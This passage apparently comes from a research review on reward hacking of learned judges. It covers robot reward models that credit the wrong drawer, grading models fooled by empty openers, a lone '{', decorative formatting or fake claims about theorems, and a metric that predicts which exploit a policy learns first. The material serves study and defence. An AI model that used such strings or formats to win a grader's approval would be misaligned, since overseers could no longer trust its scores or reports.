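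This reduced the average score of wrong-drawer failures from 0.61 to 0.19, while successes stayed at about 0.6. Policies trained on the new scores did about as well as those trained on true completion. Success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9. In the cube arrangement where Robometer had caused problems, wrong-cube stacks fell to zero and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical robot, policies trained in simulation with this method opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, down from 24.2% with the ordinary Robometer reward.

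As a control, Luo and colleagues rendered the frames a second time without moving the objects back. The policies handled the wrong object about as often as before, so rendering again was not enough on its own. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved more than a millimetre, also failed. The starting policy had nudged another drawer in 85 of its 88 successes, and training with this rule cut successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

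The method needs a simulator that can put objects back and a list of the objects named in the instruction. A designer who trains directly on a physical robot has no stored positions and cannot render the scene again. The new frames also hide any disturbance to other objects, so a robot that opened both drawers could earn the full reward. Luo and colleagues checked for this and found that the upper drawer opened about as often as under the control reward. But if a task requires leaving other objects alone, the designer would need to add a separate penalty for disturbing them.

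Other repairs require labels. The researchers trained a small classifier on 384 attempts at the drawer task, labeled as successes or failures from the simulator's records. Policies rewarded by this classifier alone succeeded 15.8 points more often, without more wrong-object failures. Multiplying the classifier's output by Robometer's score gave no further benefit, so the much larger judge was unnecessary on this task.

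A reference image may also help a judge. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL*, asked a general-purpose model whether a robot had closed a faucet. The model's accuracy rose from 42% to 100% when it also received images of the task before the attempt and after a success. But in another test, when the robot's arm was far from its position in expert recordings, the model recognised only 20% of the successes. Their system therefore selects the frame that looks most like a success before the model judges it. They didn't test the system on tasks where the robot must choose between two similar objects, such as drawers, where a picture of the correct drawer open could help.

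### The same attempt with a reworded instruction

Demo2Reward works because a judge's verdict can change when its instruction does. This sensitivity is a weakness when the instruction is reworded but the task stays the same. For example, in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), a judge scored the same recording as a failure for "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and as a success for "After picking radish, place in pink bowl".

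Jeung and colleagues tested this on 2,390 recordings of real robots, with 21,673 reworded instructions. Three language models checked each rewording, and the researchers discarded it if any model found a difference in meaning. The judges scored each attempt from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a contradiction when the same recording got a 1 or 2 with one wording and a 4 or 5 with another.

Some rewordings only swapped in synonyms, some changed the sentence structure, and others described the desired result instead of the action, or the reverse. The last kind generally caused the most contradictions. Given those rewordings, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite contradicted itself on 61% of recordings, GPT-5.1 on 30%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 16%, RoboReward-8B on 11%, and the smaller version of RoboReward on 9%. These models are no longer the newest, but newer ones may still have the problem, because neither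 larger size nor written reasoning reliably made a judge more consistent.

Jeung and colleagues also had the judges choose the best of 20 attempts at a task. Across 11 judges, those that contradicted themselves more often tended to choose worse attempts. This could partly reflect accuracy, since some of the more consistent judges also made smaller errors. A comparison of three judges with similar average errors is more convincing. On the five-point scale, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's choices fell 1.3 points short of the best available attempt, compared with 0.8 for GPT-5.1 and 0.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

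Averaging the scores from several wordings reduced the contradictions but didn't remove them, and it requires more calls to the judge. The researchers also trained a small Qwen3-VL model on labelled attempts, with a penalty for giving different scores to equivalent instructions. On the hardest rewordings, its contradiction rate fell from 20.0% to 5.7%. The small version of RoboReward, which started from the same model family but had no such penalty, had a rate of 8.6%, so much of the improvement may have come from training on labelled attempts.

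None of these tests involved reinforcement learning, so they are not evidence of exploitation. The designer normally chooses one instruction for all of training, so the agent can't switch to a wording that earns more reward. But equivalent wordings can produce different false positives for the agent to find, much as a reworded prompt led the NetHack agent to a different strategy.

A consistent judge isn't necessarily accurate. RoboReward was among the most consistent judges in these tests, but Luo and colleagues found that it rewarded opening the wrong drawer. A judge that ignores which drawer the instruction names will give the same score however someone words the request. To catch this, tests also need instructions that differ by one important word, such as "middle" and "top", where the score should change.

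## Language models that learn wording and formats their judges accept

A judge that grades a robot has to work out from images what the robot did. Grading a written answer seems much easier, especially when the judge already has the correct answer and only has to decide whether the policy's reply agrees with it.

When a reference answer is available, a designer could instead check replies against it with a hand-written program. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025; a different team from the one that designed BiMI) tested three such programs on mathematics answers. The programs almost never accepted a wrong answer, but they rejected about 14% of the correct ones, including a reply of 45° where the reference was π/4. On science questions, the best of the three recognised only 58% of correct answers. A language model is much better at recognising the same answer written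 in different ways, but it may also accept a reply that contains no answer.

### A policy that stopped answering

Zhao and colleagues discovered this problem when one of their training runs collapsed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. The replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the KL divergence from the starting policy rose sharply.

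The researchers then gave the trained policy about 5,000 new questions. It replied "Thought Process:" and nothing else to 94% of them, and "Let's solve this problem step by step." to another 3%. Almost all the remaining replies were similar openers with no answer after them. The judge marked about 90% of the replies as correct.

The run included a penalty for KL divergence, but it was a weak one. Suppose the starting policy gave the bare reply "Thought Process:" once in 100,000 attempts, which is an invented figure. Raising its share to 94% gives a divergence of

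0.94 × ln(0.94 / 0.00001) + 0.06 × ln(0.06 / 0.99999) ≈ 10.6 nats.

The run multiplied the divergence by 0.01, so the penalty would be about 0.11, while the phrase earns a reward of about 0.9. Switching to the phrase would therefore increase the policy's net reward unless its ordinary answers already earned nearly 0.8. Zhao and colleagues also normalised the rewards, which changes the exact balance, but a penalty of this size does little to discourage a phrase that the judge nearly always accepts.

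### Which judges accept an empty reply

After the collapse, Zhao and colleagues tested other judges with ten replies that contain no answer. Four were a blank space or a punctuation mark, and six were openers such as "Solution", including translations of that word into Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. They submitted each reply as the answer to every question in five test sets. They prompted the general-purpose models to answer NO if a solution was unclear or incomplete.

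The table shows how often six of these judges accepted two of the replies on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and MATH, a set of harder ones.

| Judge | "Thought process:", GSM8K | Lone colon, GSM8K | "Thought process:", MATH | Lone colon, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 90.9% | 90.8% | 87.8% | 86.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.7% | 23.1% | 24.2% | 29.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 86.5% | 89.2% | 88.7% | 91.7% |
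| GPT-4o | 21.1% | 24.4% | 22.3% | 10.0% |
| o1 | 34.0% | 16.9% | 10.8% | 6.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2.6% | 15.0% | 23.8% | 53.6% |

These models are no longer current, but newer judges can have the same weakness. Lyu and colleagues found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, rejected nearly all the strings they tried but accepted one.

Larger judges were sometimes easier to fool. In the Qwen2.5 family, the 32- and 72-billion-parameter models accepted more empty replies than the 7- and 14-billion-parameter ones. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a large judge sometimes solves the problem itself and compares that solution with the reference. An empty reply would then pass whenever the judge got the problem right.

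They partly tested this idea by removing the question from the prompt, so that the judge had nothing to solve. Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate over the ten replies fell from 88% to zero on GSM8K and from 79% to 3% on MATH. On NaturalReasoning, a set of more general questions, it fell only from 62% to 50%. Their explanation fits the math results well, but most of the false positives on the general questions must have another cause. Removing the question also isn't always practical, because a judge may need it to tell whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

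Asking the judge to reason before giving its verdict was less dependable. Zhao and colleagues had each judge write out its reasoning five times and took the majority verdict. Averaged over all the tests, this lowered Qwen2.5-72B's false-positive rate from 67% to 51%, but it raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 13% to 40%.

Blocking the ten known replies would not be enough either. The researchers searched about 1.5 million short texts for others with meanings similar to the English openers. GPT-4o accepted one of these, "Let's do this step by step.", as a correct answer to half of the GSM8K problems.

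### Retraining the judge on empty replies

Zhao and colleagues then trained a judge to reject openers. They started with 160,000 replies that an earlier team had collected, each labelled YES or NO. They then had GPT-4o-mini solve problems step by step, kept only the first sentence of each solution, and added 20,000 of these sentences as new replies labelled NO. Such a sentence typically states the task without beginning to solve it. None of the ten test replies was among the new examples.

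The fairest comparison is with the earlier team's judge, which started from the same Qwen2.5-7B model and trained on the same 160,000 examples.

| Judge | Average over all tests | Highest rate in any test | "Thought process:", NaturalReasoning | Lone colon, NaturalReasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no extra training | 12.6% | 31.0% | 20.3% | 23.2% |
| Trained on 160,000 examples | 1.1% | 11.5% | 10.9% | 11.0% |
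| Trained on those plus 20,000 openers | 0.1% | 2.9% | 2.0% | 2.9% |

Most of the improvement over the original model seems to have come before Zhao and colleagues added any openers to the training data, though the untrained model also used a different prompt. The openers helped most on the general questions, where they cut the average false-positive rate over the ten replies from 5.2% to 0.7%. They also made the judge less likely to accept lone punctuation marks, even though the openers were whole sentences. The retrained judge agreed with human graders about as well as the earlier one, so it had not simply learned to answer NO more often.

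Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the judge that had accepted "Thought Process:" in the collapsed run, labeled the original 160,000 examples. The smaller model trained on those labels but accepted far fewer empty replies, probably because most of the examples were real attempts at an answer, which the larger model usually judged correctly.

A policy that can answer more than 3% of the questions correctly would earn more reward by trying to answer than by giving a reply that the judge accepts 3% of the time. A policy in training can write anything, though, so it could still find a reply outside the ten tested that the judge accepts more often.

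### A more accurate judge that made training worse

Huang and colleagues saw a policy find such a reply after they had improved their judge. They checked answers with a hand-written program first and sent only those it rejected to the judge. The judge can then recover correct answers in unusual formats, but it can only add reward, so any wrong answer it accepts receives full reward.

With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B as the judge, this worked well. The policy, trained from Qwen2.5-7B, averaged 57.3 on six mathematics tests, compared with 55.0 for a policy trained with the program alone.

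The researchers then trained the judge further on about 20,000 examples of its own reasoning that had reached the same verdict as GPT-4o. Among answers that the program had rejected, 73% of those the judge accepted were correct, up from 68%. It accepted 62% of the correct answers in this group, up from 49%.

But when they trained a new policy with this better judge, the reward surged after about 450 steps. They also had GPT-4o grade answers from each saved version of the policy as a check. Its grades stopped rising with the reward and later fell steeply. The policy had learned to submit a single symbol such as "{" or a long string of random characters.

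The judge's written reasoning shows why it accepted these replies. In one example, the reference answer was 0.3 and the reply was "{". The judge took the missing 0.3 from the reference answer, treated the reply as {0.3}, a set containing one number, and argued that such a set is equivalent to the number itself. In another example, the judge copied the random string, stopped reasoning and declared the two answers equivalent.

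Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a second set of mathematics problems and a set of science questions. The table gives the best test score from each run. A third judge, general-verifier, comes from another research team.

| Training questions | Program alone | Program and improved judge | Program and general-verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (mathematics) | 55.0 | 55.6 | 57.0 |
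| Skywork-OR1 (mathematics) | 58.7 | 55.5 | 60.6 |
| WebInstruct-Verified (science) | 41.4 | 35.9 | 45.0 |

On the science test, the policy trained with the improved judge did slightly worse than the untrained model, which scored 36.4. These figures understate the damage, because they come from the best point in each run rather than the end.

A more accurate judge is not necessarily easier to exploit. General-verifier was more accurate than the improved judge, and the policies trained with it showed no sign of exploitation. The accuracy test used models' genuine attempts to solve the problems, so it did not measure how a judge would score an answer that was just a bracket.

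Huang and colleagues also tested the judges with 13 kinds of deceptive reply. Further training raised their judge's average false-positive rate from 12.3% to 18.8%. The rate for random strings fell from 20.8% to 10.6%, but random strings were one of the two exploits that the policy learned. A policy can learn a reply that the judge accepts less often than others, as long as it tries that reply and earns enough reward from it. The next section covers how to predict which exploit a policy will learn.

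The rate for the category that included "{" rose only from 23.6% to 29.5%, but that figure is an average over several symbols. When Lyu and colleagues tested "{" alone, the original judge accepted it on 13% of problems and the improved one on 63%. They also taught policies to produce such strings occasionally, then trained them against both judges. The policies exploited the improved judge in all three runs and the original judge in one.

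The extra training may not be the only reason for the difference, because the two judges also had different prompts. Only the improved judge's prompt included the question, and only the original judge's prompt said to reject nonsense such as a random string. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that including the question can make a large difference. Lyu and colleagues gave each judge its usual prompt, so their experiment doesn't separate the effects of the training and the prompts either. Testing both judges with both prompts would separate them.

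The larger version of xVerify, a judge that gives a verdict without writing any reasoning, accepted only 0.4% of the deceptive replies. When Huang and colleagues trained a policy with it, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's grades throughout. They think judges that write out their reasoning are more vulnerable because a strange reply can lead the reasoning astray. This is plausible but can't be the whole explanation, because Zhao and colleagues' general-purpose judges also gave one-word verdicts in the main tests, and some of them accepted "Thought process:" about 90% of the time. The judge trained on 160,000 labelled replies was much more robust, so learning directly from correct verdicts may matter more than leaving out the reasoning.

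### A format that GPT-4o marked as correct

A person would notice a reply of "{" at once, but other exploits look like careful answers. Wang also found policies that earned reward with ordinary wrong solutions. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a policy that learned to make wrong answers look well organised.

Su was training models to decline questions that have no answer, and wasn't looking for reward hacking. The 16 runs paired each of four models with each of four mixtures of training questions. One mixture contained only factual questions from HotpotQA, and GPT-4o compared each reply to the reference answer. Another contained only mathematics questions, which were checked without GPT-4o. The last two contained equal shares of both (45% each in one, 40% each in the other), plus some unanswerable questions.

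Nothing looked unusual in 15 runs. But in the run that trained Qwen3-4B on HotpotQA alone, accuracy on SimpleQA, another set of factual questions, stayed at about 5% for 400 steps and then rose to about 95% within a few hundred more. GPT-4o had graded this test too. The model had never trained on SimpleQA, so it was hard to see how it could have learned the answers.

Su checked how many replies contained the reference answer or its main words. In a sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, GPT-4o accepted 31.3% of the replies (about 47), but only 6.7% of all replies contained the reference. Of the accepted replies, 40 lacked the correct answer. (Su's opening summary gives the 6.7% as a share of accepted replies, but the table shows that it's a share of all replies.) Before training, 8.0% had contained the reference, so the model had not become more knowledgeable. Su doesn't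 explain why GPT-4o accepted 31.3% of replies in this sample but 95% on the training curve.

The false positives were systematic. When GPT-4o graded the same replies five times, the share it accepted varied by about one percentage point, and it gave at least 95% of the replies the same grade every time.

The accepted replies were much longer and had a distinctive style, with headings, bold text, bullet points and sections labelled "Key context:" or "Final Answer:". On HotpotQA, 59% contained a third-level heading, compared with at most 22% in any other run. About 55% had a "Key context" section, compared with at most 13% in other runs, and these sections often contained invented information.

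To test whether the format was responsible, Su asked GPT-4o, and later GPT-5, to add structure to existing replies without changing their answers. GPT-4o then graded the new versions.

| Replies from | Questions | Accepted as written | Reformatted by GPT-4o | Reformatted by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-4B | SimpleQA | 5.3% | 17.3% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B trained on HotpotQA | SimpleQA | 31.3% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
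| Untrained Qwen3-4B | HotpotQA | 24.0% | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-4B trained on HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 50.7% | 46.7% | 45.3% |

Reformatting raised the acceptance rate of the untrained model's replies in all four comparisons. It lowered the rate for the trained model's replies in three, which makes sense if those replies already had a format that GPT-4o favoured. On SimpleQA, however, the trained model's rate rose by ten points, nearly as much as the untrained model's, so the pattern is less consistent than Su suggests.

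The test may also be flawed because GPT-4o and GPT-5 store many more facts than Qwen3-4B, and either could have corrected an answer while reformatting it, despite the instruction. Checking the new versions for the reference answer would show how often this happened. A more direct test would strip the headings and extra sections from the trained model's replies and grade the rest.

### Why the other runs didn't learn the format

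Su doesn't test why only one run learned to do this. The four runs on mathematics alone never earned reward from GPT-4o. In the eight mixed runs, GPT-4o judged fewer than half of the questions, so the format had fewer chances to earn reward. But the other three models trained on HotpotQA alone with the same judge didn't learn the format either, so GPT-4o's preference for it was not enough to cause exploitation.

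Those three models may have rarely written in this style to begin with, or Qwen3-4B may have found it by luck. With one run for each combination, we can't tell which. Repeating the Qwen3-4B run with different random seeds would be an easy way to find out.

One experiment suggests that whether a model learns to exploit a judge's bias also depends on the training questions. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, researchers trained Qwen3-4B with a judge deliberately biased to give a fixed bonus for one feature, such as a particular format or self-praise. The model learned to exploit the format bonus on general instructions but not on health questions, perhaps because it rarely used that format in health answers. It learned to praise its own answers on both. On health questions, training with the self-praise bonus lowered its test score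 from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without the bonus raised it to 47.4.

After finding the problem, Su replaced the judge's long prompt, which had many examples and special rules, with five lines asking whether the two answers meant the same thing. Su has since trained many more models and has not seen the problem again. This is encouraging, but only one of the 12 runs with the old prompt led to exploitation. If each new run carried the same 1-in-12 risk, the chance of seeing no exploitation would be 35% in another 12 runs and about 4% in 36. Su also uses the new judge for both training and testing, so a milder exploit could raise both scores without a suspicious jump. Checking how many accepted replies contain the reference answer might reveal one.

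### Puzzle descriptions that misled a labeller

Text written to accompany an answer can mislead a judge even without reinforcement learning. Pourcel, Colas and colleagues (2023), in *Generating a Diversity of Challenging Programming Puzzles with Autotelic Generative Models*, built ACES, a system that writes Python puzzles and archives them by the combination of programming skills each one requires.

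At each step, ACES picks a combination of skills and shows a language model, the generator, three existing puzzles from nearby parts of the archive. The generator writes new puzzles for the chosen combination. Another model tries to solve each one 50 times, and ACES discards any puzzle that this model never solves. A third model, the labeller, then decides which skills each remaining puzzle needs, and ACES files the puzzle under those skills.

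In early experiments, the generator also wrote a description of each puzzle. It often produced a simple, generic puzzle and listed the requested skills in the description, even when the puzzle didn't need them. The labeller based its labels on the description. Dharna and colleagues report that in a test that began with only three puzzles, most of the archive ended up mislabelled, so the system seemed to produce a much greater variety of problems than it did.

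This was evolutionary search, in which a program keeps some candidates and uses them to produce new ones. The generator received no reward, and its policy never changed. But the false labels often named rare combinations of skills, so ACES chose those puzzles as examples more often, and the generator imitated the puzzles' misleading descriptions. As in reinforcement learning, a behaviour became more common because a judge had accepted it, but here it spread through the examples in the prompt.

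The generator may have written the first misleading descriptions by simply repeating its instructions, since ACES had told it which skills to use. Dharna and colleagues describe this as lying, but the descriptions would have been the same in either case.

A program that edits prompts can also exploit faulty scoring without reinforcement learning. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that repeatedly rewrote a judge's instructions to make its ratings of code closer to human ratings. One rewrite replaced all the grading criteria with a placeholder, and the judge stopped giving ratings. The scoring software then filled in 3 out of 5 for everything. This was closer to the human average than the judge's real ratings, so the system kept the rewrite.

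Pourcel and colleagues fixed ACES by having a model describe each finished puzzle without being shown which skills the generator had been asked to use. In Dharna and colleagues' version, the labeller received only the code. Either way, the generator could no longer influence the label by naming the right skills.

Designers can apply the same idea to question answering by sending the judge only the final answer. This would have removed the headings and "Key context" sections from Qwen3-4B's replies, though Su didn't try it. But it wouldn't stop every exploit. Huang and colleagues' judge received only the extracted answer and still accepted "{".

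## Predicting which flaw in a judge training will exploit first

Testing a judge with deceptive replies shows which ones it accepts, but not which of them a policy will learn to write. Huang and colleagues saw no exploitation of their original judge, even though it accepted many such replies. They suspected their policies weren't strong enough. In November 2026, Lyu and colleagues at Columbia University tested a simpler explanation, that a policy can't learn a reply it almost never writes.

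### Exposure

A pattern earns reward only when the policy writes it and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues multiply the two rates to get the pattern's exposure:

N × p × F.

Here N is the number of answers per training step, p is the share of the starting policy's answers that show the pattern, and F is the judge's false-positive rate for it. The result is how many rewards per step answers with the pattern should receive at the start of training.

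Suppose a policy writes 256 answers per step. In 2% of them it gives no answer and only claims that its advanced algorithms have found the answer to be correct, which the judge accepts 61% of the time. In another 0.5% it claims that some unnamed theorems prove the answer correct, which the judge accepts 90% of the time. The exposures are

256 × 0.02 × 0.61 ≈ 3.1 and 256 × 0.005 × 0.90 ≈ 1.2.

The claim about theorems fools the judge more reliably, but the claim about algorithms earns nearly three times as many rewards at first. Each reward makes the policy more likely to repeat the pattern, so the claim about algorithms should spread first.

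### Planting the patterns

Lyu and colleagues searched about 175,000 answers from the study's policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, for 14 known patterns, most of them from Huang and colleagues' tests. They found only 19 examples. Even a judge that accepted them all would give only about one reward for them every 36 steps.

The researchers therefore planted the patterns before reinforcement learning, by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing some of them with a fixed string for each pattern. They made three versions of the policy, and each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples in one version, 1.2% in another and 4.0% in the third. This separates how often the policy writes a pattern from how easily the pattern fools a judge. Outside an experiment the two could be correlated, for instance if a judge gives high scores to a format that the policy already writes often.

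They then measured p from 4,000 answers by each fine-tuned policy and F from 471 test problems. Training lasted 300 steps, with the judge's verdict as the only reward, while an answer checker hidden from the policy tracked which answers were really correct. There were 36 main runs:

- 24 runs combined four judges, the three policies, and either easy or hard problems.
- Nine runs tested three more judges on hard problems.
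- Three control runs used policies with no planted strings.

### The pattern that spread first

The policies exploited a judge in 12 of the 36 runs. The table shows how well each measurement, taken before training, predicted the pattern that a policy exploited first. The AUROC shows how well each measurement separated exploited patterns from the rest in the 24 runs with the main judges.

| Prediction based on | Correct first pattern | AUROC |
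|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Starting frequency alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Judge's ordinary accuracy | cannot name a pattern | 0.379 |

In five of the 12 runs, the pattern had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest starting frequency, but it had the highest exposure. The false-positive rate has a good AUROC partly because the judges rejected many of the strings almost every time, which makes those patterns easy to rule out. It is much less useful for choosing among the patterns that a judge accepts.

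Exposure also helps explain why all three policies exploited Huang and colleagues' improved judge but only one exploited their original judge. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 led to exploitation in the main runs, and the original judge's highest exposure exceeded 1.92 only with the policy that exploited it.

The level of 1.92 comes from the same runs it describes, so the three additional judges are a fairer test. The level correctly predicted whether exploitation would occur in eight of their nine runs. One of these judges, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, accepted "{" on 85% of problems and almost nothing else. Lyu and colleagues correctly predicted that it would be safe with the policy that had the lowest dose of "{".

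A perfect score in 12 runs is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the runs share three starting policies and many of the contests were probably not close, given that the highest dose was 13 times the lowest. The results also don't establish that multiplying the two rates is exactly right, because a formula that gave starting frequency anywhere from about half to one and two-thirds times the weight of the false-positive rate would have ranked the same 12 patterns first.

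### Predictions recorded before training

In six more runs, Lyu and colleagues planted only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. The policy wrote one of them more often, and the judge accepted the other more often. The researchers recorded which pattern they expected to spread first. They also predicted when, using a formula fitted to the main runs:

step ≈ 281 / exposure^1.03.

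Doubling the exposure therefore roughly halves the wait.

| Judge | Pattern with higher exposure | Other pattern | Predicted step | Actual step | Other pattern's step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | algorithms, 3.33 | theorems, 1.35 | 82 | 60 | never |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | algorithms, 3.37 | theorems, 0.89 | 81 | 50 | 70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{", 4.33 | "Thought process:", 1.46 | 62 | 40 | 50 |
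| Qwen2.5-7B | "{", 4.55 | "Thought process:", 1.24 | 59 | 40 | 170 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | theorems, 3.23 | fake system notice, 1.43 | 84 | 60 | never |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | theorems, 3.66 | fake system notice, 1.55 | 74 | 50 | never |

Exposure correctly predicted which pattern would be exploited first in every run. The false-positive rate alone would have given the wrong answer in the first four runs, and starting frequency alone would have done so in the last two. Exploitation always began earlier than the predicted step, but within the wide ranges the researchers had recorded, such as steps 44 to 153 for the first run.

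In these pairs too, one pattern's exposure was more than twice the other's. The researchers had required a clear gap before training, and they dropped another pair because the measurements were too uncertain to tell what each score predicted. This was a sensible way to test exposure against the rival scores, but it doesn't show how often exposure predicts correctly when two patterns have nearly equal exposure.

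### Why only hard prompts led to exploitation

Problems were hard if the original policy had solved them once or twice in eight attempts, and easy if it had solved them five to seven times. There were twelve pairs of runs, and the runs in each pair differed only in problem difficulty. In seven pairs, the policy exploited the judge on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, and the reverse never happened. On easy problems, even patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 did not spread.

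The judges accepted 14.7% of the planted patterns on both sets, so they were no stricter on easy problems. The difference comes from how GRPO turns a reward into an advantage, the number that determines how strongly training reinforces an answer.

Take a group of eight answers to one problem, and let q be the share that the judge accepts. There are 8q answers with a reward of 1 and 8(1 − q) with a reward of 0, so the average reward is q. An accepted answer is 1 − q above this average, and a rejected one is q below it. The squared differences add up to

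8q(1 − q)² + 8(1 − q)q² = 8q(1 − q).

To get the standard deviation s, divide by 7 (one less than the number of answers) and take the square root:

s = √(8q(1 − q)/7).

The advantage of an accepted answer is its distance above the average divided by s:

A = (1 − q)/s = √(7(1 − q)/(8q)).

If the judge accepts one answer in the group, q is 1/8 and A is √6.125, or about 2.47. If it accepts seven, q is 7/8 and A is √0.125, or about 0.35. (*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides by 8 instead of 7, which gives 2.65 and 0.38.)

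| Answers accepted out of 8 | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.47 | −0.35 |
| 2 | 1.62 | −0.54 |
| 4 | 0.94 | −0.94 |
| 6 | 0.54 | −1.62 |
| 7 | 0.35 | −2.47 |

Training reinforces a "{" that fools the judge more strongly on hard problems, where it is often the only accepted answer in its group, than on easy ones, where the judge also accepts several correct answers. In the first ten steps, exploitable judges accepted 19% to 23% of answers to hard problems and 61% to 67% of answers to easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore had about 2.6 times as large an advantage on hard problems as on easy ones.

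Rejected attempts matter too, and they make the contrast even sharper. A pattern with false-positive rate F gains (1 − q)/s when the judge accepts it and loses q/s when the judge doesn't, so its average advantage is

F(1 − q)/s − (1 − F)q/s = (F − q)/s.

A pattern's average advantage is positive only if the judge accepts the pattern more often than it accepts the policy's answers in general. For example, the algorithms claim has an F of 0.61. If q is 0.21, as on a typical hard problem, the claim's average advantage is about +0.92. If q is 0.64, as on an easy one, it is about −0.06, so training makes the claim slightly less common. Lyu and colleagues found that multiplying p by this average advantage, on a slightly different scale, raised the AUROC from 0.974 to 0.993. Most of the gain came from easy problems.

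*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that dividing by s biases training by weighting questions differently according to their difficulty. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, which covers the software used in the Columbia runs, explains how to turn the division off. Difficulty would still affect exploitation without it. The advantage of an accepted answer would be 1 − q, which is still about twice as large on the hard problems, and F − q would have the same sign as before.

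The two sets drew on different mixtures of sources, so the comparison between them isn't perfectly clean. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) also suggests that easy tasks aren't always safe. The company trained a small model to write short texts that met a list of requirements, with a secret bonus for the word "silver". The word appeared in half the texts after 38 steps when the requirements were nearly impossible to meet. It took 47 or 51 steps when every text met them, and 58 or 77 when the model could gradually get better at meeting them.

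The two results are compatible because a text can meet the requirements and also contain "silver". Once every text meets them, only the bonus can make one text score higher than another. By contrast, a policy that writes "{" gives up the chance of a correct answer, so on an easy problem it could lose reward.

The order of training problems may affect how soon a policy starts to exploit a flaw. In *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), policies learned to cheat on coding tasks whose automatic tests were faulty. Exploitation began sooner when easy tasks came first than it did with many other orders. The researchers suspect this happened because the hard tasks were left for later, when few correct solutions competed with the cheats.

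### How a second pattern takes over

Exposure describes the starting policy, so it predicts only which pattern spreads first. In three of the first four runs in the table of recorded predictions, the other pattern spread later and had replaced the first by step 300. The later pattern's exposure before training was below 1.5 each time.

The formula (F − q)/s explains how this can happen. At the start of those runs, q was about 0.21. The theorems claim had a larger average advantage than the algorithms claim, but the policy wrote it only about a fifth to a quarter as often, so the algorithms claim spread first. Once the algorithms claim fills most of each group, q rises to about 0.61, and writing that claim no longer beats the average, while writing the theorems claim, with an F of 0.90, still does.

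In all six runs in the study with a second exploited pattern, the judge accepted the later pattern more often than the earlier one, which fits this account. The false-positive rate therefore matters more as training continues, much as strong pressure in the drawer experiments favoured whichever outcome scored highest. But a pattern can take over only if the policy still writes it occasionally. In the first run in the table, the policy had stopped making the theorems claim before that claim could take over, and the algorithms claim remained.

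### Masking a single pattern

Once designers know about a flaw, they might write a rule that rejects answers exploiting it. Lyu and colleagues tested this by repeating four of the hard-problem runs with one pattern masked, meaning a program rejected answers with that pattern regardless of the judge's verdict.

In two runs, the researchers masked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate. This didn't change which pattern the policy exploited first, because it had been exploiting a different one. In the other two runs, they masked the pattern that had originally spread first, and the policy exploited another one instead. This delayed exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other.

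The researchers had again recorded their predictions. Exposure predicted the right pattern in three of the four runs, and the false-positive rate alone did so in none. In the remaining run, exposure ranked the fake system notice first. The judge accepted the notice only 30% of the time, compared with 26% for the policy's answers overall, so writing it brought almost no advantage. The score based on average advantage ranked the notice lower but also put the wrong pattern first. That pattern had an exposure of 2.15, and the one that spread had an exposure of 2.04. The six two-pattern runs had avoided such close exposures.

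Fixing the string that fools the judge most often can therefore have no effect at first, while fixing the one the policy is exploiting may delay the exploit by only a few training steps. It would make more sense to fix every pattern with substantial exposure before training, then measure again. A designer should also check that the rule doesn't make the real task harder. When Prime Intellect added a requirement to avoid the letter "v", which rules out "silver", the requirements became harder for the model to meet and it exploited the bonus more.

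The number of errors a fix removes from a judge isn't enough to predict how accurate the trained model will be. In *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026), a tiny model learned multiplication from a faulty checker. Two fixes that removed the same number of the checker's errors led to true accuracies up to 38 percentage points apart.

The reason seems to be that some wrong answers work on more problems than others. Li and colleagues had the checker accept one wrong answer on each of 64 problems, and varied how many problems shared it. Before training, wrong answers made up 12.8% of the accepted answers. After training, this share fell to 2.5% when every problem had its own wrong answer. When all the problems shared one, it averaged 16%, though runs differed widely. The same network answers every problem, so a rejection on one problem also makes that answer less likely on others. A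 string such as "{" can be the same wrong answer on every problem, so accepting it is an especially important error to fix.

### What the planted patterns leave open

The three control runs, which had no planted strings, showed no exploitation in 300 steps, even though they used hard problems and the judge that was easiest to fool. In a separate test against Huang and colleagues' improved judge, an unaltered policy wrote only five of the patterned replies in 76,800 answers. These results are reassuring for a policy of 1.5 billion parameters and a short run, but Huang and colleagues' larger policy learned to write "{" for the same judge in a longer run without planting. The Columbia experiments don't show whether exposure would have predicted that exploit.

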